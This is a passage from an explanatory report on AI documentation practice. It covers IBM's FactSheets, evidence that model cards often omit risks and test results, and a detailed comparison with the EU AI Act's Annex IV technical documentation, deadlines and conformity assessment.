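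Studies of published documents suggest the concern about omissions is justified. Winecoff and Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil society organization, reviewed 37 proposed frameworks, including FactSheets, and 21 empirical studies. In one large study they cite, fewer than 30% of public model cards contained evaluation results. *RiskRAG* (2025), cited by Hofmann and colleagues, found that only 14% of model cards mention risks and that 96% of those were identical. Some of this may be laziness or ignorance, since almost anyone can post a model online. A business selling to banks would probably take more care, but it would also have more to lose by admitting a fault.

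The replies in Hind's papers address part of the problem. The ban on removing test results keeps bad results in a FactSheet, but it doesn't affect services that have no FactSheet. A legal requirement would cover those services too, which is a strong argument for the position in the CLeAR framework.

But a requirement might make companies more nervous about what they write. One of Kawakami's participants said legal departments discourage companies from disclosing risks because admitting they knew of a harm could make them liable. Chmielinski and colleagues leave open the research question of how to encourage developers to document shortcomings and reduce the legal or financial risk of doing so. Limited legal protection for candid disclosure might help, but it could also protect a company that recorded a danger and did nothing about it.

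### Trade secrets

Hind's co-authored papers accept that companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. The CLeAR framework would let developers redact personal data, details that could help an attacker, and design elements whose release would harm their ability to compete. Regulations would ultimately determine what companies had to disclose.

The competition exception could become very broad if companies could interpret it themselves. The composition of the training data, for example, might be both a commercial secret and the best explanation of why a model fails for some patients. A regulator could get the full document and the public a redacted one. Direct testing could also help, since an assessor can check a model's error rates without learning how it works. But Piorkowski and colleagues note that giving outsiders access to a model may still expose sensitive or proprietary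 information.

### Does documentation change what companies do?

Winecoff and Bogen found little direct evidence that documentation improves governance. They describe an experiment by Karen Boyd in which 23 practitioners received a scenario and a dataset, and some also received documentation for it. Those with documentation were more likely to notice ethical problems without prompting, but both groups had trouble planning what to do about them. In another study, staff who labeled data understood that racial identity is complicated, yet their organization still used a few fixed categories because of business demands. Better documents would not have given the staff the power to change that decision.

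The review also found that organizations usually give documentation low priority unless a regulation requires it or a client asks for it. So Arnold and colleagues were right that customers can create an incentive, but customers have to know to ask for documentation. A later version by Winecoff and Bogen covers 22 studies and again finds that a lack of incentives and resources is a major obstacle. They chose studies for their relevance and did not try to find every one, so the review identifies obstacles better than it shows how common they are.

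Several people in the interview study doubted that publishing a problem would lead anyone to fix it. One said of a document for facial analysis software that "a more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better". Another read about the limitations of a product that detects emotion in text and thought they were so serious that the company shouldn't be selling it. The CLeAR framework largely accepts this point and treats documentation as only one part of accountability. It adds review by auditors and the possibility of taking a harmful system out of use.

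Participants also worried that a list of warnings could shift responsibility from the company to its users. Arnold and colleagues accept that customers may misuse a service, innocently or maliciously, and that a FactSheet can't fully prevent it. They suggest FactSheets could form the basis of service agreements between suppliers and customers. Such an agreement could clarify which of them was at fault, but it wouldn't by itself give a rejected loan applicant or a misdiagnosed patient any right to complain.

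## How do FactSheets compare with the EU AI Act's technical documentation?

The EU AI Act will require the company behind a high-risk AI system to write a file called the technical documentation. The file covers much of the same ground as a FactSheet, but its main readers are public authorities and official assessors, and it is meant to show that the system complies with the law. As of December 2026, the requirement does not yet apply.

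### What Hind and his co-authors wrote about European rules

In November 2019, before the Act existed, Hind and his co-authors quoted from a checklist that the EU was piloting, written by an expert group advising the European Commission. One question was whether an AI system might interfere with its users' decisions "in an unintended way". Hind and his colleagues gave such questions as an extreme example of what software can't answer. They also asked who should vouch for the facts in a FactSheet: the company itself, a standards body or a certification agency. They noted that the EU was looking into this and left the question open.

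Richards and colleagues expected the contents of FactSheets to vary by industry and by the regulations that govern each industry. The template they sketched in 2020 for a city's ethics board includes the instruction "Describe GDPR compliance in detail", referring to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law.

The same year, Francesca Rossi and Aleksandra Mojsilović set out IBM's position in *Accelerating the Path Towards AI Transparency*, which Hind did not sign. IBM had taken part in the EU expert group, and they presented FactSheets as a supplement to the group's finished checklist. They wanted any regulation to recognize that different users need different information. They also wrote that a FactSheet is "not meant to explain every technical detail" or reveal proprietary information about an algorithm. A FactSheet with those limits would probably not be detailed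 enough for the Act, which requires providers to explain the general logic of their algorithms and their main design choices.

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Piorkowski and colleagues cite the proposal among AI rules that they describe as mainly qualitative, with no target values. That is still a fair description of the Act's list of required documents. A provider must report its metrics and explain why they are suitable, but the list doesn't set scores that a system must reach.

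In the 2024 CLeAR paper, published by the Shorenstein Center, Hind and his co-authors focused on the Act's assessments of risk, impact and privacy, which they called useful for accountability but "distinct from the documentation" they were proposing. This undersells the final Act, which also contains a long list of things to document. They go further than the Act, however, in wanting documentation to be mandatory for datasets, models and AI systems in general, whereas the Act's technical documentation is compulsory only for high-risk systems.

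### Who must write the file, and for whom?

Article 11 of the Act makes the provider responsible for the technical documentation. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex IV*, an annotated copy of the relevant part of the law, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use can therefore be a provider, and so can a company that gives its system away. The Act also covers providers outside the EU that sell there, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

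A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit. Annex I lists product safety laws, and the Commission's example for this category is AI in robot-assisted surgery. A provider may conclude that an Annex III system poses no significant risk and so isn't high-risk. The provider must still document that assessment before release, and authorities can request it.

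The provider must complete the technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and then keep it up to date. The file must contain test logs and dated, signed test reports, which are hard to reconstruct honestly afterwards, although a company could in principle write most of the file in the last few weeks before launch. IBM's idea of recording facts as the work happens would help providers produce these test records.

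The technical documentation must contain enough information for national authorities and notified bodies to judge whether the system complies. A notified body is an independent organization that an EU country has approved to assess products. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can also obtain documentation through the authority that supervises the market. A rejected loan applicant has no such access under these provisions, and so would in practice depend on one of these bodies to examine it. The company using the system receives the instructions for use, which are part of the documentation.

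### When does the duty begin?

Article 11 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the regulation, the main reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that would enforce the rules.

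The Act is more lenient towards systems already in use by the relevant date. A private bank that starts using a credit model in mid-2027 won't need the technical documentation until it significantly changes the model's design. Providers of high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives companies some reason to launch before the deadline and avoid major redesigns afterwards. It also covers many older systems, whose records are probably the worst.

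The amending law also requires the Commission to produce a simplified form for small and medium-sized enterprises and for slightly larger firms known as small mid-caps. Notified bodies will have to accept this form. The companies must still cover the same elements, but can do so in less detail.

### The 39 questions and the nine headings

The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out the contents of the technical documentation under nine headings. The table compares these with the 39 sample questions that Hind and colleagues gave to developers in 2019. The comparison is original to this report. The IBM team wrote its questions before the Act existed and let developers add or remove items, so a gap in the table shows what a company would need to add today.

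| Annex IV heading | Closest FactSheet questions | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description, including purpose, version, hardware and instructions | Purpose, outputs, intended use and steps for using the service | Good on purpose; nothing on hardware |
| 2. Design and development, including data, testing, cybersecurity and human oversight | Algorithms, training data, bias checks, test methods and results, security | Good on data, testing and security; nothing on human oversight |
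| 3. Monitoring, functioning and control, including limitations and foreseeable harm | Possible risks, unsuitable uses, explainability, performance on unfamiliar data | Partial; nothing on human oversight |
| 4. Why the performance metrics are suitable | Test methods and results | Weak; no reasons for the choice |
| 5. Risk management system | Possible risks and plans for a security breach | Weak; no overall system |
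| 6. Changes during the lifecycle | Date of last update, learning from new data | Partial; older FactSheet versions could help |
| 7. Standards applied, or other ways of complying | None | None |
| 8. EU declaration of conformity | None | None |
| 9. Monitoring after release | Checks for drift and periodic testing | Good, but no formal plan |

The two lists match most closely on data. The FactSheet questions cover which datasets the developers used, how they transformed them, whether they checked them for bias and whether any data is synthetic. Annex IV covers the data's origin, selection, labeling and cleaning, and uses the researchers' word "datasheets".

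The Act is stricter about testing. A FactSheet records results, while Annex IV requires all test reports, each signed by the people responsible. A team that leaves an unflattering test out of a FactSheet may only be breaking company policy. Leaving it out of the technical documentation would break the law, although an authority would still have to discover that the test existed.

The most important gap is in risk management. One FactSheet question is whether the developer knows of possible bias, ethical problems or other safety risks, which the developer could answer with a single example. Under Annex IV, the provider must describe its whole system for finding and reducing risks. The regulatory specialist in IBM's healthcare trial noticed much the same gap.

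The sample questions also omit human oversight, the arrangements for people to supervise a system and step in when it goes wrong. For a credit model, an authority would want to know whether loan officers can understand a low score and overrule it. The longer list by Arnold and colleagues does cover whether a person reviews the output before anyone acts on it, but an authority couldn't tell from that alone whether the person can review it properly.

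A company could close some of these gaps by attaching a list of standards and a copy of its declaration. But the file must also describe processes for risk management and oversight, and a company that doesn't have them would need to set them up first. Turning a good FactSheet into a compliant file may therefore involve much more than extra writing.

FactSheets also contain some information that Annex IV doesn't specifically require. The sample questions cover whether people consented to the use of their data, whether an outside party tested the service, and who was on the development team. European privacy law deals with consent separately, but a customer might still want the answer in the same document. A company that replaced its FactSheets with Annex IV files could leave out information its customers want.

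### Two kinds of declaration

FactSheets began as a voluntary version of the supplier's declaration of conformity. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to sign an EU declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements and to include a copy in the technical documentation. In both cases the supplier vouches for its own product, but the requirements in the Act are legal ones, and EU countries must set penalties for breaking them.

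Before signing, the provider needs a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether the system meets the requirements. Who carries it out depends on the system:

- For most uses in Annex III, including credit scoring and recruitment, the provider assesses itself.
- For biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition and emotion recognition, a notified body may have to do it. A provider that has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards can choose to assess itself.
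- For AI in regulated products, the manufacturer follows the procedure in the product's own safety law, with the AI requirements added. If that law allows self-assessment, the manufacturer can use it only after applying harmonised standards or official common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, came out that month, and the others were still in development.

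Arnold and colleagues had a similar problem in 2019, when suppliers had few published standards to declare conformity with. The EU has made the declaration compulsory but had to postpone it, partly because standards were lacking. If the standards are still missing when the rules apply, providers will have to describe their own solutions in detail under heading seven. Authorities would then have to judge each solution separately, which would make files harder to compare.

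The Act's rules on who should check are fairly close to what Arnold and colleagues proposed in 2019. Providers often assess themselves, and outside bodies handle a limited set of systems. The main change is that providers can't opt out. This helps loan applicants, since a bank can no longer decline to document its model. But credit scoring is among the self-assessed uses, so an outsider might look at the bank's file only after something has gone wrong.

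The Act also requires some companies to share information with each other, whereas Arnold and colleagues relied on customers to press suppliers for FactSheets. Under the European Union's amended rules, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model or other component must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give. If another firm adapts a system for a high-risk use, the original provider must explain known weaknesses, allow access for testing and share enough documentation to assess compliance. It can be fined if it doesn't.

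However, the original provider owes the new one nothing under this rule if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. For example, a company that sells a general chatbot could say this in its terms. A firm that then used the chatbot to screen job applicants would have to document the system without the company's help.

### New templates or adapted FactSheets?

A company preparing for the Act could extend its FactSheets or adopt a template designed for the purpose. In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) argue that new templates are necessary because no existing format, including FactSheets, both covers the entire AI lifecycle and meets the Act's requirements.

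Lucaj and colleagues also find that two formats other researchers designed with the Act in mind are useful but not detailed enough. Use Case Cards describe a system's intended purpose and the people it involves, while AI Cards summarize its technical features and risk management.

Their alternative is a set of three linked templates, for data, models and applications. The team responsible for a dataset documents its collection and labeling, and teams that build models from it refer to that document instead of copying it. Each version stays fixed, much as in IBM's scheme, so that people can trace past results. The researchers filled in the templates for a dataset of skin tones, a model that picks out people in photographs and a safety system for construction sites.

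The comparison with Annex IV supports the criticism of the 2019 questions more than it supports a criticism of FactSheets in general. Lucaj and colleagues describe FactSheets as an expansion of model cards, with added information on origins, safety and security. By 2020, Richards and colleagues had moved on to a method for creating a different template for each kind of reader. A company could use Annex IV's nine headings as one of those templates and let software fill in version numbers and test results. Annex IV asks for information "as applicable to the relevant AI system", which leaves room for some tailoring.

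Even with a flexible method, somebody has to turn phrases such as "key design choices" into questions a data scientist can answer, and TechOps attempts this for the Act. The seven-step FactSheet method begins by asking readers what information they need. For the Act, lawmakers have already answered much of that question, which should help, since the developers in the 2019 study struggled to know what their readers would need. Companies would still benefit from asking authorities how much detail is enough.

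The Act offers some support for both views. Its nine headings are a common minimum, so an authority supervising fifty banks would receive fifty files with the same basic contents. But smaller firms will get their own form, and the Commission may reduce the requirements for a product whose safety law already gives equal protection. The European Union also dropped a proposed mandatory template for providers' plans to monitor systems after release, so that providers could adapt those plans to their own organizations. A voluntary template is due by 2 September 2027.

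This looks like a sensible compromise. Lawmakers and the Commission, not individual companies, decide most of the exceptions, so the files should stay reasonably comparable.

Developers still seem to need practical help. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), which examines how people on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face refer to the law, calls for documentation templates, automated checks and clearer guidance on what the Act covers. The high-risk rules don't apply yet, so no provider has had to defend an Annex IV file under them, whether it used TechOps, a FactSheet or something else. The first cases will show how much detail authorities expect.

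### General-purpose models

Since 2 August 2025, a separate chapter of the Act has applied to models that can perform many different tasks, such as large language models. Providers must generally keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on their models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. According to Lucaj and colleagues, the Commission's template for the public summary covers the data's origin, the main collections and other sources.

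There are no harmonised standards for these models, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any, according to the European Parliament. The Commission recommends a code of practice instead, but following it doesn't give a provider the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

These duties don't replace the technical documentation required for a high-risk system. A company that builds a CV-sorting tool on someone else's language model will still need Annex IV documentation for the tool, which must explain how the company used or modified the model.
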